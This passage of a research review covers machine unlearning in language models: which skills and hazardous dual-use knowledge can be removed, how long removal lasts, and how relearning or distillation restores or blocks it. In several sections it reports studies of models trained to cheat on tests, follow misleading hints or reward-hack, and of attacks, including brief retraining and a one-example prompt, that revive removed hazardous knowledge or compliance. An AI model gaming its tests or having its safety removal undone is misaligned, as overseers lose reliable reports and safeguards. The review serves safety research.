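Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) studied centrality through the training data in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*. They unlearned 48 kinds of text from Llama 2 7B, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on 31 benchmarks. The kinds ranged from books and Wikipedia to individual programming languages and solutions to individual types of algorithm problem.

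Their method alternates between gradient ascent on the unwanted text and ordinary training on other text. Whenever perplexity on held-out samples of the other text rises above its original level, the method trains on the other text until perplexity returns to that level. It stops when the unwanted text is as hard for the model to predict as a scrambled version was for the original model. Scrambling keeps the vocabulary but destroys the meaning, so this stopping point is meant to represent a model that retains only the text's vocabulary.

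Removing books had the broadest effect, hurting 16 capabilities more than the average removal did. The count was 14 for GitHub code and 14 for shell scripts (short programs for operating a computer). The table shows scores in percent for some of the removals. RACE tests reading comprehension, LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage, and HumanEval and MBPP test writing short Python programs.

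| Text removed | RACE | LAMBADA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 73.3 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 17.0 |
| Books | 25.1 | 63.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 16.8 |
| GitHub | 31.3 | 66.5 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| Wikipedia | 26.6 | 71.3 | 17.4 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Python | 35.5 | 71.6 | 14.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| HTML | 33.2 | 73.4 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 0.8 |
| Prolog | 42.5 | 73.3 | 15.3 | 14.6 | 18.8 |

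Removing Python eliminated nearly all of the model's ability to program in Python and lowered its other scores by a few points. Removing Prolog, a little-used language for logic programs, barely changed the scores in the table. Removing books reduced the model to guessing on RACE, which offers four answers per question. It still programmed as well as before, so even a broad kind of text did not support every ability.

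Some of the differences are hard to explain as losses of skill. HumanEval and MBPP test nearly the same ability, yet removing GitHub code ruined the HumanEval score and left the MBPP score mostly intact, while removing HTML did the reverse. Some of these edits probably changed how the model formats its answers, which could also partly explain a broad drop across benchmarks.

The algorithm problems show how hard it can be to isolate a narrow skill. Whichever of 17 types the researchers removed, from sorting to graph problems, HumanEval fell to 6.1% or lower, MBPP to 10.0% or lower, and RACE to between 28.7% and 33.1%. Removing only knowledge of sorting should have left most of the test programs unaffected. Either the 17 types depend on the same programming skill, or gradient ascent on any of them damages that skill.

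In a separate check, Zhao and colleagues removed Wikipedia's mathematics articles. Perplexity rose about fivefold on mathematics, from 5.6 to 28.1. It nearly doubled on physics and rose by 42% on chemistry, 15% on psychology and 2% on linguistics. The paper describes psychology as unaffected, which understates the 15% rise, but the order of the subjects fits the idea that removal does more damage to subjects that share more content with mathematics.

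The study measures the effects of one removal method, and these may differ from what the model originally gained from each kind of text. It had no retrained models for comparison and used a sample of 2,000 items to represent each kind. Gradient ascent on ordinary prose may damage reading simply because it penalizes common words and sentence patterns. Meta has not published the composition of Llama 2's training data, so nobody outside the company can check whether the text with the broadest effects was also the most frequent.

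The repair step was meant to restore perplexity on the other text, but the model still lost 15 points in reading comprehension when books were the target. Average loss on retained text can therefore look normal even when a central skill has deteriorated.

### Subjects with harmful and harmless uses

Practical interest in removing skills mostly concerns biology, chemistry and computer security. Repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the flaw, and the two tasks share vocabulary, concepts and much of the reasoning. Removing only the harmful use therefore requires separating it from legitimate uses within the same subject.

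Researchers often measure the harmful side with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to dangerous work in these three fields. Random guessing scores 25%.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, developed a method called LOCUS that looks for the separation in the model's internal representations. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and in nearly the same form. LOCUS then works in three steps:

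1. It swaps internal representations between the two questions of a pair, one part of the network at a time. If this changes how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, LOCUS selects that part for editing.
2. In the selected parts, it computes the difference between the representations of the two questions and finds the few directions that account for most of the differences. It removes from these directions any overlap with directions important for retained text, then weakens the weights' response to what is left.
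3. It runs 100 steps of gradient-based forgetting on a small share of the weights, after removing the part of the gradient that would affect the retain loss.

The hazardous and retained directions overlapped partially. On a scale from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (the hazardous directions lie entirely among the retained ones), the overlap was between 0.19 and 0.32 for the three models and three subjects. The measured effect was also somewhat concentrated, with a fifth of the components in Qwen3-8B accounting for about 58% of it. Editing a few of the highest-ranked components usually lowered WMDP scores more than editing the same number of random ones, but this advantage shrank as the number of edited components grew. These results are more favorable to localization than the one Lee and colleagues obtained with invented authors.

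On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS reduced the average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9%, but the MMLU score only from 67.4% to 64.9%. Gradient ascent on the whole network reached a similar WMDP score, 39.8%, but lowered MMLU to 56.8%. The subjects were also separable. Removing biology lowered the biology score by 27 points and the computer security and chemistry scores by less than one point each.

These figures don't settle the hardest part of the question, because MMLU averages 57 subjects and a loss confined to harmless biology would barely change the score. LOCUS takes the difference between a hazardous question and its harmless partner, which cancels out whatever they have in common, so knowledge that both need should mostly stay in place. That protects legitimate biology, but the model would then also keep the ordinary facts from which a hazardous answer could be built.

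Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, started from the harmless side instead. The method, OBU, records the representations of about 2,000 harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones. It finds the directions V that contain 95% of their activity and builds the matrix

P = I − VVᵀ

Every change ΔW to a weight matrix then becomes ΔW·P. If a representation h lies entirely within the protected directions, Ph = 0, and the edited layer's output for h is unchanged. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only about 8% of the available dimensions, which left plenty of room for an edit that avoided them.

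Lack of room was evidently not the main obstacle. One version of OBU uses gradient ascent on text about cyberattacks, restricted by P. It made Qwen3.5-4B less willing to help with hazardous requests, reducing the share it complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%. But the model lost very little knowledge, and its WMDP score for computer security fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B, which hardly ever refused before the training, still complied with nearly everything afterward. Ronchetti suggests that the training pushes a model toward refusals it already tends to give.

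OBU did reduce knowledge in the model Granite-4.2-3B, but with serious side effects. The next table compares LOCUS and OBU by how much of a model's lead over random guessing each one removed. The WMDP scores for LOCUS are averages over three subjects, while those for OBU cover only computer security. "One-step OBU" subtracts hazardous directions from the weights without training.

| Model and method | WMDP | MMLU | WMDP lead lost | MMLU lead lost |
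|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 62.1 → 39.8 | 67.4 → 56.8 | 60% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 62.1 → 38.9 | 67.4 → 64.9 | 63% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, LOCUS | 58.7 → 39.9 | 62.8 → 59.6 | 56% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, one-step OBU | 41.1 → 39.1 | 57.1 → 54.6 | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained OBU | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 5% | 2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B, trained OBU | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 77% | 73% |
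| Granite-4.2-3B, one-step OBU | 38.4 → 31.5 | 52.4 → 41.1 | 52% | 41% |

On Granite, trained OBU destroyed general knowledge almost as thoroughly as knowledge about computer security. Protecting 99% of the harmless activity instead of 95% raised the MMLU score to 43.3%, but it also raised the WMDP score to 33.3%. General knowledge probably suffered partly because the protected directions came from harmless questions close to the target, leaving history, law and the other MMLU subjects unprotected. Ronchetti also counted a harmless question as preserved if the model answered it instead of refusing, even if the answer was wrong, so the near-perfect scores on this measure don't show that the model kept its harmless expertise.

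LOCUS looks much more selective in this comparison, but the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. For Gemma-3-4B, which appears in both papers, Das and Roy report 58.1% on the computer security questions before removal and 40.6% after, while Ronchetti measured 41.1% for the original model, about what Das and Roy found after removal. Different test questions or prompts could explain part of the gap between the two original scores, though 17 points is a lot. The LOCUS paper also gives inconsistent figures for gradient ascent. It states that Qwen3-8B kept 87.4% of its general performance, but lists no benchmark on which the model kept more than 86%. It would be unwise to rely on the exact size of LOCUS's advantage until other researchers have reproduced it.

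Neither method passed a demanding test of recovery. Das and Roy started several treated models from a WMDP score of about 40% and trained them briefly on the removed subject. The score rose more slowly after LOCUS than after other methods, but still substantially, and Das and Roy describe recovery as delayed, not prevented. OBU's WMDP score did not recover during 100 steps of further training, but it had dropped by only 1.2 points in that test, or about 23 of 1,987 questions, so there was very little to recover. Compliance was easier to restore. When the prompt began with one harmless question and its answer, the treated model complied with 15.8% of hazardous requests, compared with 1.5% without the example.

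### What separates the removable skills from the others

The amount of practice explains little of this pattern. The model had learned to recite passages almost perfectly, yet recitation was the easiest capability to remove. Arithmetic was the next easiest, although models practice it a great deal. Both seem to depend on directions in the weights that contribute little to most other predictions. Reading and logical reasoning were the hardest to remove with the curvature edit, which is expected if the model uses the same weights to predict much of the training text.

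The survival of these skills doesn't show that they are impossible to remove, because the edit was designed to keep the directions with the most curvature. Deleting those directions would very probably destroy logical reasoning, along with much of the model's other ability. A central skill is therefore hard to remove without damaging others. The same applies on a smaller scale to biology or computer security. LOCUS suggests that knowledge specific to hazardous questions may be separable, but the knowledge they share with harmless work can't be removed without harming that work, however precise the method.

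## Behavior trained by fine-tuning and by reward

A model learns reading, arithmetic and biology mostly in the first stage of training, called pretraining, which uses general text, often trillions of tokens. Developers then train it on much smaller sets of example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and often with reinforcement learning. These later stages teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and sometimes to cheat on tests. If the amount of training made a capability hard to remove, behavior added late should be easy to remove. The DUET experiments already suggested that the stage matters, since a round of fine-tuning reversed whether popular or rare facts were harder to remove.

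### Fine-tuning as a change in use

Early evidence suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its abilities, not the abilities themselves. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only *b*. In some runs, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so a model could succeed by counting *a* and adding one.

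In some models, fine-tuning apparently left the original ability in place and made only a small addition to it, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". When pretraining had included very few examples of counting b and the fine-tuning was gentle, switching off 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and weakened the new one. They also fine-tuned story-writing models to stop producing plot twists. After fine-tuning at the lower of two learning rates, classifiers could still detect twists in the models' internal representations almost as well as before, and the models relearned to write twists faster than a model that had never read any.

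The counting experiment also varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that were about a, from 50% to 99.9%. Most of the rest were about b. After fine-tuning, the ability to count a came back within 100 to 1,000 steps in models with more practice at b, but took about 3,000 steps in models that had practiced almost only a. So more practice at counting a did not make the ability more durable. Fine-tuning probably had to change less of what a model used to count a if the model could already count b.

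Later work on knowledge is consistent with this. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that training after pretraining leaves a model's knowledge stored in largely the same places, but changes some other properties more. Fine-tuning that seems to remove an ability may therefore only hide it. By the same logic, developers might be able to remove a fine-tuned behavior without disturbing the underlying abilities.

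### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the amount of data directly determines which behavior persists. Under this effect, which they call elasticity, a model disturbed by further training tends to keep the behavior it learned from the larger dataset, normally the pretraining text, and lose what it learned from the smaller one.

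Their argument treats the model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a model that predicts well also compresses well. For a dataset Dᵢ, the compression rate is essentially the average loss:

γᵢ = average of −log₂ p over the tokens in Dᵢ

Suppose a model is trained on a large dataset D₁ (pretraining) and a small one D₂ (alignment, or training in the desired behavior), and is then disturbed by training on a still smaller dataset D₃. According to the theorem, the rate for D₂ changes about k times as fast as the rate for D₁, where k = |D₁|/|D₂|. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more.

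A simple count shows how this could happen. Suppose D₁ answers a question with A 1,000 times, D₂ answers it with B 10 times, and the model's probabilities match the combined counts. One more A lengthens the code for B by 0.0014 bits but changes the code for A by only 0.000014 bits. The ratio of these changes is 100, which is k. If the extra example gives a third answer, C, both codes lengthen by 0.0014 bits, so the result in this example depends on what the new data contains. The theorem assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

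A larger problem is that the theory treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once. In the example, the theory predicts that the model would answer B only 1% of the time, but a model fine-tuned on B last would probably answer B nearly every time. Order matters in practice too. The *Hubble* models lost texts that had appeared only early in training.

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the later version had already trained on everything the earlier one had, so the earlier outputs may just have been more familiar to it.

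In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behavior, either safe answers or positive film reviews. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behavior. The models trained on more examples of the desired behavior performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended lower. This is evidence against the idea that heavier fine-tuning makes a behavior more permanent. It also fits poorly with the theorem, which implies that behavior learned from a larger D₂ should change more slowly. Because the second round of training taught the opposite behavior, the models may have learned something new instead of returning to what they learned in pretraining.

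The evidence that longer pretraining makes behavior trained afterward less durable comes from versions of the model TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. With more pretraining, the desired behavior declined faster at first and more slowly later. Larger models showed the same pattern. But the extra tokens were general text, so the experiment does not show that a skill practiced more often in pretraining lasts longer than one practiced less.

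### Sensitivity after long pretraining

Another possible explanation for the TinyLlama result is that longer pretraining makes a model easier to disturb in general. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but worse after the same kind of instruction tuning, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions. On average, it fell to the level of a version pretrained on half as many tokens.

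To isolate the cause, the researchers trained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged predictions of ordinary text more in models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns its features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Each new feature improves the network but also gives noise something more to damage. When the network learns feature n, its loss with noise changes by at least

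(2ds² − σₙ)σₙ

where d is the network's width, s the size of the noise and σₙ the strength of the feature. If d = 100 and s = 0.05, learning any feature weaker than 0.5 makes the noisy network worse.

A model's sensitivity to random noise reflects the average curvature of the loss, and the damage from an unlearning step grows with the curvature in the direction of that step. Longer pretraining could therefore make a removal step of the same size cause more collateral damage, whatever the method. Springer and colleagues tested fine-tuning and noise, not unlearning, and found no decline from longer pretraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. The effect would also apply to the whole model, so rarely practiced skills would become riskier to remove as well as common ones.

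### How little reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not noticeably changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Repeating the reinforcement learning while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced nearly the same model.

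The changed weights were spread over almost every layer, and the changes had nearly full rank, so they could not be reduced to a few directions. But longer training did not keep changing more weights. In one run, the share of unchanged weights leveled off at around 80%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 20 times as many steps.

Examples from the study show that whether the training text resembles what the model would already write matters more than reward, which does not itself seem to be the cause.

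| Model and training | Text close to the model's own | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | yes | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised training on its own selected answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | no | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | no | 7.7% |

Rounding may explain much of the sparsity. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traces it to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. For weights near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of less than half that size can be rounded away. With a more precise format, the model performed the same but the sparsity was gone. Reinforcement learning may therefore change most weights by tiny amounts rather than a few weights by large amounts.

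Researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, using either example answers or a reward for success. The main finding was that, at the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reward kept more of their earlier scores on unrelated tests.

The loss of earlier skills was predicted by how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. This shift, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

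Rewarded training tends to keep this divergence small because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second and fourth are correct. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence of the new distribution q from the old distribution p, Σ q log(q/p), is then 0.92. If the model instead learns from examples that always give the fourth answer, the divergence is 2.30. In the image classifier, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reward is not essential here either.

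### Whether a small change is easy to reverse

A developer who kept the model's earlier checkpoint, meaning its weights from before the reinforcement learning, can reverse the change trivially. It can also go only part of the way back. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, blend a fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones to recover general abilities and natural-sounding output that the fine-tuning had damaged:

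W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

where W₀ holds the earlier weights and W₁ the later ones. They want to keep the new behavior, but the same formula can undo it. Setting q = 0 restores the earlier model exactly, whether training changed 5% of the weights or all of them. But it also discards everything else the model learned in between. A developer who wants to keep better reasoning and lose only a habit of cheating has to separate the two.

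Sparsity helps little without the checkpoint, because the finished weights don't show which of them changed. A fifth of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model is 1.4 billion, and even a complete list of the changed weights would not include their old values. Mukherjee and colleagues found that separate training runs tend to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of the changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. But both runs started from the same model, which a developer without the checkpoint doesn't have.

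### Attempts to remove trained habits

Several experiments from 2026 tried to remove habits that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Most came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer and an example response that followed the hint. After fine-tuning, the model followed hints to wrong answers on 70% of the questions it could answer correctly without a hint, up from 26%.

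Fine-tuning on 1,000 honestly answered questions reduced this share to 5.9%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 6.6%. The researchers' method, PEARL, which also rewards the model for recovering partway through a cheating answer, reduced it to 2.0%. Accuracy without hints, which had dropped from 57.5% to 45.5%, returned to between 56% and 59%. After training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the models still followed hints in only 4% to 12% of cases. All three methods made the model harder to mislead than it was originally, so they probably taught it to resist hints as well as removing the habit.

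Gradient ascent left the rate at 45%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, it reduced the rate to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered fewer than 1% of the questions with hints.

A second 2026 experiment, reported in *Behavioral Couplings*, found that 50 steps of NPO could remove a fine-tuned behavior that the model had learned together with another one. When the researchers then trained the other behavior further, the removed one appeared in none of 100 responses for each of three models.

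Some fine-tuned behavior disappears without any attempt to remove it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* that harmless later fine-tuning could erase a behavior while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The behavior lasted longer if the model had first trained on synthetic documents about the principles behind it. This is some evidence that more training, or earlier training, makes a behavior more durable, but it comes from a single run, and the documents also presented the principles in a different form, which may also explain the result.

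Training a model on more examples of a behavior does not always strengthen it. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on 605 demonstrations of cheating, mixed with harmless examples. Leaving out 151 of the demonstrations did not change how much the model cheated, but replacing those 151 with honest answers lowered its cheating score by 21 points on a 100-point scale.

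These habits came from example answers, not reward. Experiments on rewarded habits have mostly tried to discourage them during the reinforcement learning itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model had learned a tendency to cheat on programming tasks from its fine-tuning examples. Penalties during reinforcement learning kept its cheating rate below 20%, and its honest performance continued to improve.

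Other rewarded habits were harder to remove. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning named the presumed source of its creative-writing prompts in 1% of responses at first and 59% after training without penalties. When the researchers penalized habits as they discovered them, some became much rarer and others persisted. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of a rewarded cheating habit by deleting neurons, but they had added those neurons for this purpose before the reinforcement learning began.

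No published experiment seems to have rewarded a habit for different lengths of time and then applied the same removal method to each model. The models in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) would suit such a test. Extending their reinforcement learning on easy coding tasks from 400 to 800 steps barely changed how often they cheated. If the habit were harder to remove after 800 steps, the extra reward would be the likely cause, because the models cheated about equally often before removal.

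There is reason to expect little difference. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, none is above average, so the reward doesn't change the model. When a model cheats 99% of the time, about 96% of groups of four contain only cheating answers, so further reward for cheating would add little.

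The same mechanism could make an established habit hard to remove with reward, even if the habit depends on few weights. If the model cheats in nearly every sampled answer, training has few honest answers to reinforce. This may have happened to Qwen3-4B in He and colleagues' experiment. Reinforcement learning alone left the model following hints in 75% of cases and reduced its accuracy without hints to 25%. Adding a short round of fine-tuning on honest answers beforehand reduced hint-following to 1.3%, though accuracy recovered only to 41%.

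## Hidden knowledge, relearning and distillation

A model that has stopped showing a capability may have lost it, or may only have stopped using it. The earlier example, in which an answer's score was a + b, shows how the second can happen. Suppose a = 3 comes from the weights that hold a fact and b = 0 from other weights, and a developer trains the sum toward zero. Gradient descent lowers both numbers equally until a = 1.5 and b = −1.5. The model no longer gives the answer, but a stays at 1.5 because the gradient is zero once the sum is zero. Later training that raises b would bring part of the answer back.

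The simplest test for hidden knowledge is to ask for it in another format. For example, some of Krishnan and colleagues' models replied "I don't know" to questions about a person but could still complete the person's biography. Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the knowledge from the model's internal representations. Or they can train the model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns, but if this training includes the removed facts, the model may be learning them again.

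### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining on different facts. They define removal strictly. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

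where I is mutual information, the amount that the weights reveal about the answer. If the true answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights should have come out no different, apart from chance.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that cannot be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and removed them from Llama 3 8B. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts, as multiple-choice questions, and tested it on the rest. The retraining could make the model willing to answer such questions again but could not teach it the answers to the test questions.

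They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, at settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. They calculated the recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. For invented birthdays the model had learned in fine-tuning, it was below 35% with gradient difference and false answers, but still high with RMU.

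Guessing inflates these rates. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the original's lead over guessing had returned. The birthdays therefore seem to have been almost entirely unrecoverable after two of the methods. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never been trained on the birthdays, and it scored at most 31%.

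For pretrained facts, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the removed years even when RMU unlearning was made strong enough to cut accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%.

The test can detect knowledge that is known to be present. Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into only the first half of a model's layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But the test could miss facts that are each hidden in a separate part of the network. It also does not suit skills such as writing code, which are hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

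### Information left in internal representations

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) used probes to measure what remains after unlearning. They trained one probe on the original model's final representation of each text and another on the unlearned model's. Both probes learned to predict whether the text belonged to the forget set, and training also pushed them to agree. The researchers call information found in both representations "residual knowledge" and information found only in the original model's "unlearned knowledge".

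In Llama 8B, residual knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in a retrained model. Gradient ascent and gradient difference left the most residual knowledge in all three models tested. How well two known attacks recovered the removed material correlated more strongly with residual knowledge (0.45 to 0.71) than with a standard test for whether a text was in the training data (0.24 to 0.51).

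The exact values are doubtful. Residual and unlearned knowledge should add up to the same total for every method, because the total depends only on the original model, but for Llama the totals range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. The probes also predict only whether a text was in the forget set, so they do not directly measure whether the model still knows a particular fact.

The low figure for RMU also conflicts with the relearning tests. Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had suppressed, and Shilov and colleagues' RMU-treated model relearned biology quickly. RMU scrambles the representations that a probe reads, and a little further training can apparently undo this. A positive probe result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one.

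### Edits that resist relearning

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) studied which weight changes persist. They made models unlearn TOFU authors, then trained them further, either on retained facts only or on retained and removed facts together. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first three columns show how readily the model reproduces the removed text, and the last shows its performance on other questions before any relearning.

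| Method | After unlearning | After training on retained facts | After training on both | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.384 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Selective pruning by Chen and colleagues | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.147 | 0.499 |

Before relearning, RMU looks slightly cleaner than a retrained model. After training on both retained and removed facts, it is by far the worst. Training on retained facts alone revived much of the text that gradient ascent had removed.

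The pruning method zeroes large weights whose inputs are more active on the forget set than on the retain set. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so training on retained facts hardly changes weights whose inputs are inactive on those facts, and edits to those weights should survive such training. The protection is weaker if the new training includes the removed facts, but this method still came closest to the retrained model. It also reduced performance on other questions by about a quarter.

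Across 30 unlearned models, the return of the text correlated more strongly with a score for how selectively an edit changed such weights (−0.78) than with how far the weights had moved (−0.36). The earlier localization experiment on TOFU, which found no benefit from editing the right weights, did not test relearning. Editing the right weights may matter more for how long removal lasts than for how well it works at first.

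In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) studied knowledge from pretraining and offered an explanation for why most unlearning is easy to undo. They looked for the directions in which a model's internal activity varies most on text about hazardous biology. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest directions stood for common English words and broad terms such as "virus". The top 50 accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text about similar subjects. Within the directions studied, these 50 received 33% to 41% of the weight changes from existing unlearning methods and 34% of those from relearning. Unlearning and relearning were thus changing largely the same directions, which are shared with harmless text.

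Their method weakens the strongest directions before each update:

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ

Here a is the activity entering a layer, the vᵢ are its 512 strongest directions, λᵢ is the strength of each, and λ_min is the smallest of these strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its contribution. The share of the update in the 50 strongest directions dropped to about 6%.

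Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had disrupted the model's handling of ordinary text by the same small amount, then trained the models on related facts that were not in the test. Across three models and five datasets, the lasting drop in the probability of the removed answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best existing method. A run took 5 to 20 minutes, and MMLU scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original. The ratio is large partly because the other methods had little lasting effect, and it does not show how close the models came to one that had never learned the subject. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports the same approach with a theoretical argument that changes in dominant directions are the easiest to undo.

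### Whether frequent or well-connected knowledge returns more readily

If shared directions are the easiest to restore, central knowledge should return more readily than isolated knowledge, because many kinds of later training would affect the directions it uses. No published experiment seems to have tested this by removing frequent and rare facts equally well and comparing how fast they returned. In Deeb and Roger's study, pretrained facts returned more readily than fine-tuned ones. The pretrained facts had probably appeared in many more texts, but they were also learned at a different stage of training.

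Shah and colleagues studied connections between facts, though they measured what prompts could bring out, not relearning. Better-connected facts were more likely to survive training on generic answers but less likely to survive gradient ascent. After gradient ascent, the models also made up answers more often when asked about better-connected facts.

The generic-answer method also reduced correct answers less than gradient ascent did. For Llama 2 13B and the US senators, correct answers fell from 55.5% to 50.6% with generic answers and to 29.4% with gradient ascent. This fits the interpretation that the generic-answer method mostly hides the knowledge, while gradient ascent damages it.

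The wording of the question complicates this relationship. Shah and colleagues reworded questions as if an official were asking, which also made them mention more connected names. After gradient ascent, the rewording raised correct answers by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and subject, though it should have lowered them if connections make facts easier to destroy. More connected names went with fewer correct answers among questions with the same type of wording, but evidently not between types. How connected a fact is therefore only roughly predicts whether it will leak, even when the removal method is known.

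### Training a new model on the unlearned model's outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested a more drastic remedy, distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. If the teacher no longer shows a capability, a student that starts from random weights has little to learn it from.

The researchers used two kinds of small model. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and aimed to remove its Korean. They trained a model with 300 million weights on English text and all four arithmetic operations, and aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each, they also trained a comparison model without the unwanted material.

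First they trained the original model to copy the comparison model's outputs, on both wanted and unwanted material, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. By that measure, the unlearning was close to perfect. But when the researchers trained the copy on Korean or multiplication, it regained the ability much faster than the comparison model did. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned about as slowly as the comparison model.

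The loss used for copying explains the difference. Its slope with respect to each of the student's logits is q − p, where q is the probability the student gives to that token and p is the probability the teacher gives. Once the outputs match, the slope is zero, whatever the weights contain. In the a + b example, the original model stops at a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, while a new student starts with both near zero and can match the teacher without building up a. The student therefore learns the teacher's outputs without copying structure in the weights that doesn't affect them.

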